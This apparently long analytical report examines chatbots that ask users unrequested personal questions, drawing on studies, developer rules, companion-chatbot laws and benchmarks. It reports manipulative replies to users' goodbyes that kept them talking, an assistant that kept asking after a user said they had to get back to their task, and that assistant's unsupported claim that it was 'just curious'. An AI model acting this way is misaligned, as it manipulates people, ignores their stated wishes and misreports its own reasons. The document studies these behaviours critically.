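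In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies to goodbyes used emotional manipulation, such as acting hurt or hinting at something the user would miss. About 74 of those 374 pressed the user with questions. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes, which shows that an app can offer emotional support without making it awkward to leave. The abstract's figure of 37% of farewells leaves out Flourish. Including it would lower the share to 31%.

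De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people talking. In their experiment, 1,161 adults each talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot running on GPT-4. The researchers told them to say goodbye and wait for the reply, after which they could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random.

| Jessie's answer to the goodbye | Average messages the participant then sent | Average time spent |
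|---|---|---|
| Wishes them a calm day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Says it exists only for them and needs them | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Is surprised that they are leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Describes grabbing their arm and refuses to let them go | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Wants to say one more thing before they go | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

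People stayed longer after every manipulative answer than after the polite one. Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, and found no significant role for enjoyment or guilt. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations examined, the participant said again that they were leaving, and in 43% the participant was polite about it, as the postal user had been.

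This is strong evidence that the last thing a chatbot writes can keep someone in a conversation they mean to end. It is weaker evidence about the effect of friendly personal questions. Jessie complained about not getting an answer, whereas the postal assistant only asked something else. The most effective answer, a promise of one more thing, resembles ChatGPT's offer of a "life changing hack" more than it resembles a personal question. The participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have had less reason to leave quickly than someone with work waiting.

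Manipulative answers kept people talking longer, but in the final experiment they also made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, especially when the answers were needy or coercive. A company that measures only how long people stay after saying goodbye would miss these effects.

### Comfort and interruption

People's discomfort with personal questions seems to depend more on the questions' relevance and the chatbot's manner than on how often it asks. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, the friendly chatbot asked for personal information about as often as the blunt one. Participants expressed discomfort in a third of the blunt chatbot's conversations, and one compared it to an interrogation, but none reported discomfort with the friendly chatbot. However, the friendly chatbot also kept its questions closer to what the participant was talking about, so the trial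 can't separate the effect of friendliness from that of relevance.

Two participants accepted some personal questions from the chatbot but objected when the questions no longer related to the conversation. One was thinking of changing jobs and asked for suggestions. The chatbot reasonably asked what was wrong with the current job, but then asked for the participant's name and age. The participant had expected questions about skills and had to repeat the original request to get the conversation back on course. The other had talked freely about siblings and childhood memories but found it odd when the chatbot suddenly asked for contact information.

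People who felt uneasy generally wanted the chatbot to deal with their concern before asking anything else. The postal assistant did that, which may be partly why its user found the conversation pleasant at first. Several people also disliked being asked more than one question at a time.

A few participants thought the friendly chatbot's stories about other people's experiences were inauthentic, and one told the chatbot that it didn't need the information because it was "just an AI". *CompanionSim* (2026), a study of how people rate humanlike chatbots, found that participants in the United States rated chatbots that behaved like companions as slightly less likable than others (a coefficient of −0.08) and had less cognitive trust in them, roughly confidence in their competence (−0.13). The effects on affective trust, the feeling that the chatbot cares, and on how human it seemed were not significant.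 The effects on likability and cognitive trust were small and came from a whole range of companion-like behaviour, so questions may have contributed little to them. They are still evidence against the assumption that people will like an assistant more if it acts like a friend.

Choice also affects how people receive emotional support. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or a person. They then had a five-minute text conversation with either the listener they wanted or the other one. Both kinds of listener were told to be supportive and empathetic. The chatbot's support was better only for people who had chosen it, although talking to it changed preferences even among people who hadn't chosen it.

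Everyone in that experiment had at least agreed to discuss something emotional. People who use companion apps have gone further and chosen intimacy, which is what the apps sell. The postal user had chosen neither, so an unrequested question would probably be less welcome to them than to any of these participants. The change in preferences also raises a separate concern that a conversation someone didn't want may still affect what they want next time. But a five-minute talk about a significant experience is a much stronger intervention than a question about someone's job.

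### Whether the questions help

The clearest cases of an assistant's questions improving its help are clarifying questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a health assistant, developed from interviews and other qualitative work, that asks about the user's situation. Its first reply contained a clarifying question 87.7% of the time, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary assistant, which asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies. The researchers report benefits from seeking this context. A person's symptoms and medical history are very private, but they change the advice. The assistant showed its answer in one column and its questions in another, so users could get some help before answering them.

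*What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing philosophical questions. It calls a question "curiosity-oriented" if it invites the user to look at evidence, assumptions or alternatives, as in "What assumptions are you making?" Asking whether work gives life meaning could qualify, but asking what somebody does for a living probably would not. The paper lists requests for personal details separately, as a problem.

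Fifty people in the United States made 230 sets of judgements comparing three replies to the same message: a direct answer, an ordinary question such as whether the user would like a straightforward answer, and a curiosity-oriented question. They usually preferred the direct answer and found it the most natural, but they more often picked the curiosity-oriented question as the one that would make them want to keep thinking or asking about the subject.

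In one example, the user is thinking of changing careers but fears regretting it. The direct answer recommends comparing finances, interests and skills. The curiosity-oriented question asks what would be hardest to give up and what the user hopes a new career would make possible. This could help more than a list of general advice. Participants were most open to questions about dilemmas, creative work and research, and less open to them when the user wanted an explanation, as someone asking about the postal service would.

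A weakness of the experiment is that its questions replaced the answer, whereas the postal assistant answered first. Participants may therefore have preferred the direct answer simply because they wanted an answer. They also rated written replies to other people's messages, and the direct answer always came first on the list, so the preference for it may be smaller in real conversations. Interest in the question may also be smaller there, because it is easier to think that a question would keep you talking than to answer it.

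Borah and colleagues also combined the judgements into a stricter measure, which counted a question as useful only if it made the participant more curious, was acceptable to ask, and did not feel burdensome or unsafe. Of 93 questions, 18 were useful by general agreement, 39 were not, and 36 had judgements too mixed or too few to classify. The researchers had deliberately included many messages where a question seemed likely to help, so the share of useful questions in everyday requests could well be lower.

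#### What real conversations add

The same paper used logs of real conversations to compare users' next messages after curiosity-oriented questions with those after other kinds of questions from the same family of models on similar subjects. In WildChat, one collection of these logs, the messages were about 11 words longer after curiosity-oriented questions, and a language model judged them to show curiosity more often, by 12 percentage points. Two other collections showed differences in the same direction.

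Users who are already interested in a subject are more likely both to get such a question and to write a thoughtful reply, so the same pattern would appear even if the questions had no effect. The researchers adjusted for the length and style of the user's earlier messages, but could not remove the problem entirely. The estimated effects were largest for users whose previous message already showed the most signs of inquiry, which suggests that the questions, if they have any effect, work best on people who were already exploring.

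The effect also didn't clearly last. When the researchers followed users for five further messages, those who had received a curiosity-oriented question showed slightly less curiosity than the others in the first three and slightly more in the fifth, by 1.4 percentage points. All the confidence intervals include zero, so a simpler reading than the researchers' suggestion that curiosity may emerge gradually is that the analysis found no reliable effect. The result is also hard to reconcile with the higher curiosity they had found in users' very next messages, although the two analyses used different standards for curiosity and different samples.

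People don't always prefer what benefits them. The paper cites research on learners who favoured methods that felt effective but taught them less, so people might benefit from a reflective question they would rather not have been asked. Enjoyment did not explain why participants kept writing to Jessie after its manipulative answers, so continued conversation is no better a guide to benefit. A developer can't conclude from a longer reply or another message that a question helped the user.

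### Who is most exposed

People in distress are the most likely to get a long series of personal questions, because they often mention feelings that an assistant then asks about. Whether the questions help depends on how well the assistant responds to the answers. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small share of companion-app users disclosed a mental health crisis and the chatbots often responded inadequately, sometimes with messages that could do harm.

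Heavy users may also be at greater risk, though the evidence is only correlational. They had worse outcomes in the OpenAI and MIT trial. In *CompanionSim*, frequent users of AI rated chatbots considerably higher on both kinds of trust, and trust may make people more willing to answer. In the steering experiment, people who felt more distress at parting from the AI were also more interested in AI companionship later, and a relationship-seeking manner slightly strengthened the link. None of this shows whether the questions make people more attached or whether attached people respond to them more.

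Least is known about the effects on children and teenagers. Zhan and colleagues recruited only people aged 18 and over, and the companion-app experiments also used adults. These experiments therefore can't show whether a 14-year-old would be less guarded about what they tell a friendly chatbot, though that is a reasonable expectation. The question matters for general-purpose assistants too. If SentuBill's screenshot is genuine, ChatGPT asked a user about the first week at high school, and that user may well have been a minor.

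## What developers' rules allow, and the arguments behind them

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document describing how their assistants should behave, and train their models to follow it. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, whose newest version dates from October 29, 2026. Anthropic's is the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Both documents leave small talk largely to the model's judgement but are much firmer about emotional dependence and respecting what a user wants.

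These documents set out the companies' aims. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*).

### How OpenAI's rules on conversation changed

The first Model Spec (OpenAI, 2024) described a setting called "interactive", which was on by default and gave the assistant "a chatty style with clarifying questions". When a request turned it off, the assistant was supposed to include only the requested content. Further instructions in the request could override either behavior.

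An off switch is useful when another program will read the output, because a program can't answer a friendly question. But the setting controlled both clarifying questions and chattiness, so a company that wanted only the clarifying questions would have had to write its own instructions. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) no longer includes this setting and lists only a limit on output length.

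The February 2025 version of the Model Spec, which OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, set a default conversational style under the heading "Be approachable". In September 2025, OpenAI expanded its principles for the default personality, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

The October 2026 revision then removed most of the detailed guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared it with the previous version and found that "be curious" and "love humanity" no longer had their own sections, though they were "not entirely removed". He thinks OpenAI was wrong to treat them as matters of style. He has a point about curiosity, because a curious assistant may ask for information that a less curious one would not, which affects the user's time and privacy as well as the tone of the reply.

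OpenAI's reason for the change is that people differ. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports the company's view that a model should adapt how it answers to each user's language, culture and individual preferences, using the user's comments and context as evidence of those preferences. This answers the forum member who said that asking about the other person is good manners in some places. Under the new approach, the model should look for signs that this particular user wants to chat.

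### When a question is appropriate under the new Model Spec

The new version has a section headed "Consider context carefully". Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* and thezvi describe several of its examples, some of which show when OpenAI wants the model to ask a question.

- A user has told GPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse, then asks for a chocolate lava cake. GPT should ask once and place the order if the user confirms.
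- The same user orders cupcakes for their child's class. GPT should not ask anything.
- A user wants a marketing plan for a group of restaurants they have discussed before. GPT should use the names it already has instead of asking again which business it is.
- A user orders pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. GPT should mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note.

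In all four examples, GPT asks only if the answer affects what it does next, which fits the first of the four tests given earlier. The last example also concerns privacy. The user never told GPT about the allergy, so OpenAI considers it a mistake to tell the restaurant without asking the user first. OpenAI also considers it a mistake to ignore the allergy. thezvi finds the case odd, since someone with a severe peanut allergy would be unlikely to order pad thai from an unfamiliar restaurant, but he agrees with the general point.

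Some reflective questions are also welcome. OpenAI wants GPT to consider how a user might feel after thinking more carefully. Its example is an angry email that the user could regret sending. GPT can raise this and "help the user reflect", but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as a decision they have already made. A question about whether work gives life meaning might suit someone about to resign, but someone who has just looked up the price of a stamp isn't facing a decision it could help with.

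#### Attention and dependence

In September 2025 OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives" to its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the section commits the company's models to the user's benefit and rules out pursuing revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. This would prohibit a question meant to prolong the chat. The section gives less guidance on a habit of asking questions that arose by accident, because nobody chose a purpose for it. In that case, a developer would have to ask whether the longer conversation benefits the user.

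OpenAI has treated some closing lines as a fault. In March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant, then a widely used ChatGPT model, to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…", according to the release notes.

Another section, "Respect real-world ties", dates from October 2025. It discourages language that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant, even when the user sees it as a companion. OpenAI made this a root-level rule, so neither users nor operators can turn it off. The rule wouldn't forbid one question about a job, but it could well apply to an assistant that asked a lonely user about their feelings every evening and never mentioned anyone else in their life.

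In December 2025, OpenAI introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* quotes the American Psychological Association, which had reviewed a draft, as saying that young people might benefit from AI tools if they balance their use with human interaction. OpenAI clarified in August 2026 which kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers. A friendly question about the first week at high school would come under these principles today if ChatGPT knew or suspected that the user was in this age group.

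#### Who can change the rules

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, with root rules first, then OpenAI's system messages, instructions from operators (whom OpenAI calls developers), requests from users, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. The 2025 version gives the example of a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

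A postal company could therefore tell the model to discuss only postage, and a user couldn't lift that restriction. The company could also tell it to ask customers about their work, as long as the questions followed the rules that rank above the company's own. OpenAI says it gives operators broad latitude because it expects those who restrict users too much to be less competitive. That argument is weaker for intrusive questions, since people rarely choose a postal service based on how its chatbot behaves.

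### What Anthropic asks of Claude

According to thezvi, Anthropic's document relies more on character and less on ranked rules than OpenAI's does, and OpenAI's latest revision may have widened the difference. An OpenAI model should therefore check which instruction applies to a personal question, while Claude should consider what a good and sensible person would do in its position.

The constitution lists curiosity among the traits Anthropic hopes Claude will have, but doesn't require Claude to question people. It also compares Claude to a good professional, who adjusts how much emotion they show to suit the situation. A doctor may be fascinated by a patient's career but still keep the conversation to the sore knee the patient came in about.

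Under the constitution, Claude shouldn't flatter people or "actively optimize for engagement or reliance". Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection; for example, someone who asks for working code may not want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

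Operators can restrict what Claude does, and Claude should generally follow an unusual restriction if it plausibly has a legitimate business reason. When a user requests something the operator's instructions don't cover, Claude should help within the spirit of those instructions. Anthropic's example is a user who asks a general coding question in a customer-service chat for a software product. This lets the user change the subject but gives Claude little reason to do so itself. Under the constitution, operators also may not use Claude to collect users' data illegally.

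Anthropic has mostly addressed cases where the assistant, rather than the user, ends the conversation. It has given some Claude models the ability to end conversations with abusive users. When a user wants to leave, the relevant principle is the general one of respecting people's right to make decisions within their own purview.

The system prompt Meta suggested for its Llama 4 models in 2025 encourages small talk in one situation, when a user is looking for chit-chat or emotional support. It warns the model against being so helpful that it fails to notice this, and adds that sometimes people just want it to listen. For everything else, Meta recommends informative replies that help people make decisions. It can be hard to tell which situation applies, but a question about the postal service seems fairly clearly to call for information.

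### The postal conversation under both sets of rules

Neither document existed in its present form in September 2024. The Model Spec at that time made a chatty style the default, so a friendly remark after the postal answer would have fit it. The table applies the current rules instead.

| What the assistant did | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, then asked what the user did for a living | Acceptable if the context suggests the user wants to chat | A matter of judgement between curiosity and professional restraint |
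| Asked two more questions, each more detailed | The user's polite answers are some evidence of interest, but they were brief | Acceptable if the user would endorse the conversation on reflection |
| Said it was just curious | Doubtful, because the model should be truthful about what it knows and does | Doubtful, because Claude's account of its reasons should match the real ones |
| Asked again after the user said they needed to get back to their task | Contrary to the user's evident wish | Contrary to the user's right to decide how to spend their time |

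The last row is the clearest case. Hardly anyone would misunderstand "I need to get back to my task", even though it is phrased as a statement rather than an instruction, and OpenAI tells its models to follow the spirit of what people write as well as the letter. A user's request also takes priority over any guideline in favour of friendly conversation.

The assistant also can't cite its own earlier questions as justification, because under the 2025 Model Spec an assistant's messages carry no authority. Asking about the user's work doesn't make that work the new task.

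The first question is harder to judge. The user had said the postal question was answered, which could mean they were finished or had a moment to spare. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI has added a default on following relevant social norms, but an American and a Dutch user may reasonably disagree about which norm is relevant. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Two well-trained models could respond differently in this situation, which is one of those.

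OpenAI's rules for agents suggest a stricter answer. Since September 2025, an assistant acting on a user's behalf must keep to an agreed scope, which covers its subgoals and costs as well as its actions. If the same standard applied to conversation, learning about the user's career would be a subgoal the user had never agreed to. But OpenAI wrote the rule for actions like sending emails and deleting files, and applying it to every stray remark would make an assistant very stiff.

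### Products designed to ask first

Some chatbots are designed to message users first. Business Insider's *Leaked docs show how Meta is training its chatbots to message you first* (2025) describes a project to train the customisable chatbots that people build in Meta's AI Studio to follow up on earlier conversations, for instance asking a film fan whether they had found any new favourite soundtracks. A chatbot could follow up only if the user had sent at least five messages in the previous 14 days, and it had to stop if the first follow-up got no answer. Under the guidelines, chatbots also had to avoid sensitive subjects that the user hadn't raised.

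Meta's limits are better than the postal assistant's behaviour in one respect, because users could end the questions by not replying. The purpose is more troubling, since the documents gave improving "re-engagement and user retention" as a goal. The question about soundtracks was therefore meant at least partly to bring people back.

ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI launched in September 2025 for some paying subscribers, also acts before the user writes. It does research overnight, based on past chats, feedback and any connected apps such as a calendar, and presents the results as a set of cards in the morning. The set is finite, and OpenAI said it wanted to avoid an endless feed. Pulse takes the initiative by offering information, so users can ignore a card without disclosing anything.

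Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that conducts research interviews, is a clear example of an assistant whose job is to ask questions. In 2025, Anthropic used it to interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each about how they worked with AI. It followed a plan that researchers had reviewed, but adapted its follow-up questions to each participant's answers. Almost all the participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7.

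Many of those questions must have resembled the ones in the postal conversation, since both sets were about people's work. But the participants had agreed to an interview and knew who would study their answers, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that people enjoy such questions in general. It does show that the wording isn't necessarily the problem. Under the four tests, the interviewer's questions are the task itself, and the participants opened the subject by agreeing to take part.

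### Laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, comes closest to naming the behaviour. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response, and keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user. The law doesn't ban such questions, but the operator of a system that does all three must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The operator must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

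The postal assistant probably falls outside this definition because a single exchange is hardly a sustained relationship. It did ask unprompted questions, though, and asking what someone finds rewarding in their work is at least close to asking about emotion. A general assistant that remembered a user's troubles and asked about them each week would come much closer to meeting the definition. A court would then have to decide whether a system is "designed" to simulate a relationship if its developer never intended the questions. The law is also narrower than the complaint in the forum thread, because "What do you do for a living?" isn't about emotion.

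California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions. That could arguably include a general-purpose assistant with memory, although the law exempts bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for suicidal users. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

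An earlier draft of SB 243 would have gone further by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging increased engagement, usage or response rates. Legislators removed this provision before the bill passed. It would have addressed questions that keep people talking, but it would have been hard to apply, since any good question encourages a response.

China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on July 15, 2026. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) reports that two of the country's largest technology companies responded by withdrawing products. One provision in the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in December 2025, which closely fits the end of the postal conversation, required emotional companionship services to give users an easy way out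 and to stop promptly when a user asked to leave by pressing a button or using a keyword. The draft also barred providers from making dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal, and proposed a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. These details may differ in the final rules.

All three governments wrote their rules with companionship in mind. Those rules give little protection to someone who asks an assistant about postage, so that person depends on the developer's own rules.

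### The arguments for and against

#### Good manners

The case for letting assistants ask personal questions rests on three claims. People seeking help often mention only part of what they need, and someone who takes an interest in them finds out the rest. Someone who knows a person also gives them better advice, and people prefer dealing with somebody pleasant. If these claims are true, an assistant with good conversational manners should serve its users better than one that only answers their questions.

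The first premise is true, but it mostly supports clarifying questions. The second supports making good use of what the user has already said. Infobae describes an example from the new Model Spec in which GPT helps someone compare job offers. GPT can take into account that the person once mentioned wanting predictable hours, as long as it states that assumption so they can correct it. It can then give personal advice without asking a new question. The premise about pleasantness supports a warm tone, which doesn't require questioning the user.

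The remaining argument concerns conversations nobody would have planned. A person might make a dull request, get an unexpected question about their work and realise that they want to change careers. This surely happens between people, and a rule against all unrequested questions would stop assistants from prompting it. The argument can therefore justify an occasional first question when the user seems to have time, but not the postal assistant's last question.

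#### The user's attention

People who object to these questions often start from the idea that an assistant is a tool. OpenAI called its assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers" in the 2025 Model Spec. On this view, a tool should serve its user's purpose, and a question the user didn't invite serves some other purpose. The question also takes attention to read and a little more to decline, because most people feel that a question deserves an answer. The assistant should therefore leave it out.

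In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, his review of the February 2025 version, thezvi questions what he sees as an implicit assumption that models are only tools. Many people also use assistants for company, and a companion that never asked anything would be a poor one. But the objection to unrequested questions doesn't really depend on models being tools. A human clerk who kept asking customers about their careers while they tried to leave would also be taking up their time.

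A better reply is that an unwanted question takes very little of a user's time. Suppose reading and ignoring it takes ten seconds, and a user who welcomes it gains something worth ten minutes. The total benefit then outweighs the time lost if more than one user in 60 welcomes the question. These figures are invented, and they leave out discomfort, which could easily matter more than the ten seconds. Still, they make the argument from attention look weak against a single well-chosen question. The argument gets stronger each time an assistant repeats the question, since the users who would have welcomed it have already responded.

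#### Personal answers as company data

A company stores what users tell its assistant and, depending on its policies and the user's settings, may use it to train models or personalise later replies. Users may not think about this when a friendly question arrives, and their task gives them no reason to take the risk. An unrequested question therefore increases the personal data a company holds without a purpose the user has agreed to. This conflicts with data minimisation, a principle in European data protection law that a company should collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose.

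In December 2025 Meta began, in most countries, using people's conversations with its AI features to personalise the content and advertisements they see. It said it would not use conversations about certain subjects, such as health, religion and philosophical beliefs, to show people advertisements. Under that policy, Meta could use a person's answer to "What do you do for a living?" to help select advertisements, but should not use their thoughts on the meaning of life.

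A developer can promise to be careful with the data but can't fully control what happens to it. In 2025, a court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order remained in force for several months.

Defenders can fairly reply that people volunteer far more than any assistant asks for, and that stored details save users from repeating themselves. OpenAI's new section on context also limits how its models use such details. In one example described by Clubic, a user's pregnancy came up in another conversation with ChatGPT. If the user wants to write to colleagues about changing restaurants, ChatGPT should mention only dietary restrictions. In another example, someone who has called themselves a committed Democrat should still get both sides of a Supreme Court decision.

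These rules restrict what a model does with information it already has, but don't give it a reason to collect more. People who volunteer something have at least decided to bring it up, whereas the postal user was answering a question from the company's product. Of the objections to unrequested questions, this seems the hardest to answer, because it holds even when the user enjoys the conversation.

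#### Whether "I was just curious" is honest

The postal assistant could honestly say it was "just curious" only if it had something that could properly be called curiosity, that curiosity had produced the questions, and the assistant had some way of knowing this.

If training has given a language model a stable tendency to seek information about people, "curious" describes that tendency reasonably well, even though nobody can settle whether the model feels curious. People also call a cat curious without a theory of its inner life. The word might fit Claude better than it fit ChatGPT in 2024, because Anthropic trains Claude to be curious.

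The other two conditions are more doubtful. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method children learn at school. Lindsey's later paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), found that Claude models could sometimes detect a concept he had inserted into their activations, though even the best did so only about 20% of the time. A model's report about itself can therefore be right, but it isn't reliable enough to accept without checking.

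"Just curious" gave the postal user a wrong or unsupported answer to a serious question, though people also invent reasons for what they do, and the phrase is harmless between friends. The word "just" made the answer worse because it denied other causes, such as a stored note or a reward in training, that the assistant was in no position to rule out.

Both companies' rules support a better answer. OpenAI wants its models to be truthful about what they are uncertain of, and Anthropic wants Claude to avoid even white lies. The assistant could have replied that it didn't know why it had asked, that it didn't need the answer to help with the post, and that the user was free to ignore the question. This would have been accurate whatever the cause, and it would have given the user an easy way to end the conversation.

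#### One model and millions of people

Unlike a friend's philosophical question, a model's habits reach everyone who uses it. If people held 100 million practical conversations a day with one assistant (an invented figure), and it asked about the meaning of work in one out of a thousand, it would ask that question 100,000 times a day. Questions also contain assumptions. "Does work give life meaning?" implies that a life needs meaning and that a job is a natural place to look for it, which many religious people, retired people and people who are happy not working would dispute. So a small habit in one model could push many people's thoughts in a similar direction without anyone choosing that.

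Anthropic takes this kind of influence seriously. Its constitution says that because all copies of a Claude model share the same parameters, their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. It also says Claude should be wary of flattening the world's diversity and should generally not volunteer opinions on controversial subjects. OpenAI's red lines forbid using its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, though an idle question about work clearly does neither.

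Millions of people also encounter the same questions in books, films and school curricula, and few would call this a threat to independent thought. Users can answer an open question however they like, and may well reject its assumptions. Defenders could even argue that widespread reflection on work would do some good.

People usually choose to read a book about the meaning of work, though, and can find out who wrote it and why. An assistant's question arrives in the middle of something else, and its wording can respond to what the person has just said. There is no good evidence yet that such questions change what people believe about work or life, so their influence is a risk rather than a known harm. Developers still have reason to count how often their models raise these subjects, because a rate too low for any one user to notice can add up to a very large number of conversations.

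## How developers test for the behaviour and decide on release

Before releasing a model, a developer can measure how often it raises personal subjects by testing it with written prompts, simulated users, employees, and a small share of real users. After release, the developer can measure this in ordinary traffic, which best shows what people experience, but any problem found there will already have reached some users.

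No published test appears to count how often assistants ask unrequested personal or philosophical questions after practical requests. The closest tests check whether models follow their developers' rules, or whether models encourage people to treat them as companions.

### Written prompts and a model judge

In the least expensive test, developers give a model a fixed set of prompts and have a second model, the judge, score each reply against a written standard. Because the prompts stay the same, developers can compare one version of the model with the next.

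In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used this method to check whether models follow their own developers' published rules. They took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had GPT-4.1 write test prompts for each, and kept 20 per statement, or 2,360 in all. Sixteen models answered them. The main measure, three-way consistency, uses a company's own model to judge whether the company's models follow its rules. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64.

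These scores are a poor way to rank the companies because each company's model was tested against a different document, and a company with easier rules would score higher. Google's rules came from Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, and Anthropic's came from its 2023 constitution.

The study also shows that judges can make mistakes by reading a rule too literally. One OpenAI rule required the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but to do so with a disclaimer and generic advice. Judges marked replies as failures for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save the person's life. A judge could make the same mistake with a rule against personal questions by penalising a health assistant for asking about symptoms.

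OpenAI published its first prompts for testing adherence to the Model Spec in February 2025, and reported a significant improvement over its best system from the previous May. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a fuller set of 596 prompts covering 225 of the Spec's clauses. Each prompt has a short note on what counts as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking scores each reply five times from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

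GPT-5 Thinking was both the judge and the top scorer, which may have raised its score a little. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise. Each clause also has fewer than three prompts on average. A model that broke a clause in one conversation out of ten would still pass all three of three prompts about 73% of the time.

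Most of these prompts are short and simple, and Guo and Wolfe list longer conversations among the things still to add. That matters for the postal conversation, because the trouble there began after the assistant had answered. But a prompt can include earlier turns, so a developer could write out the postal conversation up to the point where the user needs to get back to their task, generate the next reply a thousand times, and count how many replies contain another question. This would take little compute and directly test for the assistant's worst mistake, but it wouldn't show how often the model starts such a conversation by itself.

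#### Benchmarks for companionship

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built the *INTIMA* benchmark from Reddit posts in which people described ChatGPT as a companion. They found 698 posts containing the word "companion", chose 53 detailed ones, and drew up a list of behaviours such as giving the assistant a name or using it in place of therapy. The benchmark has 368 prompts covering 31 of these behaviours. A judge decides whether each reply reinforces companionship, maintains a boundary or does neither.

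INTIMA's label "user retention strategies" comes very close to describing the unrequested question. It covers follow-up questions that keep a conversation going beyond the user's need for information. In one example, a user thanks the assistant for being the only one who truly understands them. Google's Gemma-3 thanks the user in return and asks whether there is anything on their mind they'd like to talk about.

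All four models in the study reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. The difference was largest for Gemma-3 and smallest for Microsoft's Phi-4, with OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in between. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable. Claude and Gemma-3 fit this pattern, as they maintained boundaries least in reply to prompts about loneliness, grief and similar troubles, but o3-mini and Phi-4 did considerably better on those prompts.

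Longer replies were more likely to receive any of the labels, so a talkative model may look worse than a brief one with the same habits. A bigger limitation here is that every prompt invites an emotional reply, so INTIMA only tests how a model treats someone who has already raised a personal subject. A model could do badly on it without ever asking a postal customer an unrequested personal question.

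*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts to test 14 models, all now old, for "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people into doing what they didn't intend. Three of the 14 models also judged the replies. On average, "user retention" appeared in 77% of replies to the relevant prompts, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

In DarkBench, however, user retention means trying to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. INTIMA uses nearly the same name for follow-up questions, so the two sets of results can't be compared. The researchers wrote the DarkBench prompts to draw the behaviour out, so the 77% figure doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use. They also tested the models without the private system prompts that the companies use in their own products.

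Kran and colleagues write that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. Replies alone can't establish intent, because a habit that emerged by accident would produce the same text. Their figures are better evidence that related models can behave differently. Claude 3 Sonnet showed user retention in 54% of replies and Claude 3 Opus in 84%, so a developer has to test each model separately.

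### Conversations with simulated users

A test that stops after one reply will miss anything that depends on what the user writes back. Developers therefore also use simulated users to produce whole conversations.

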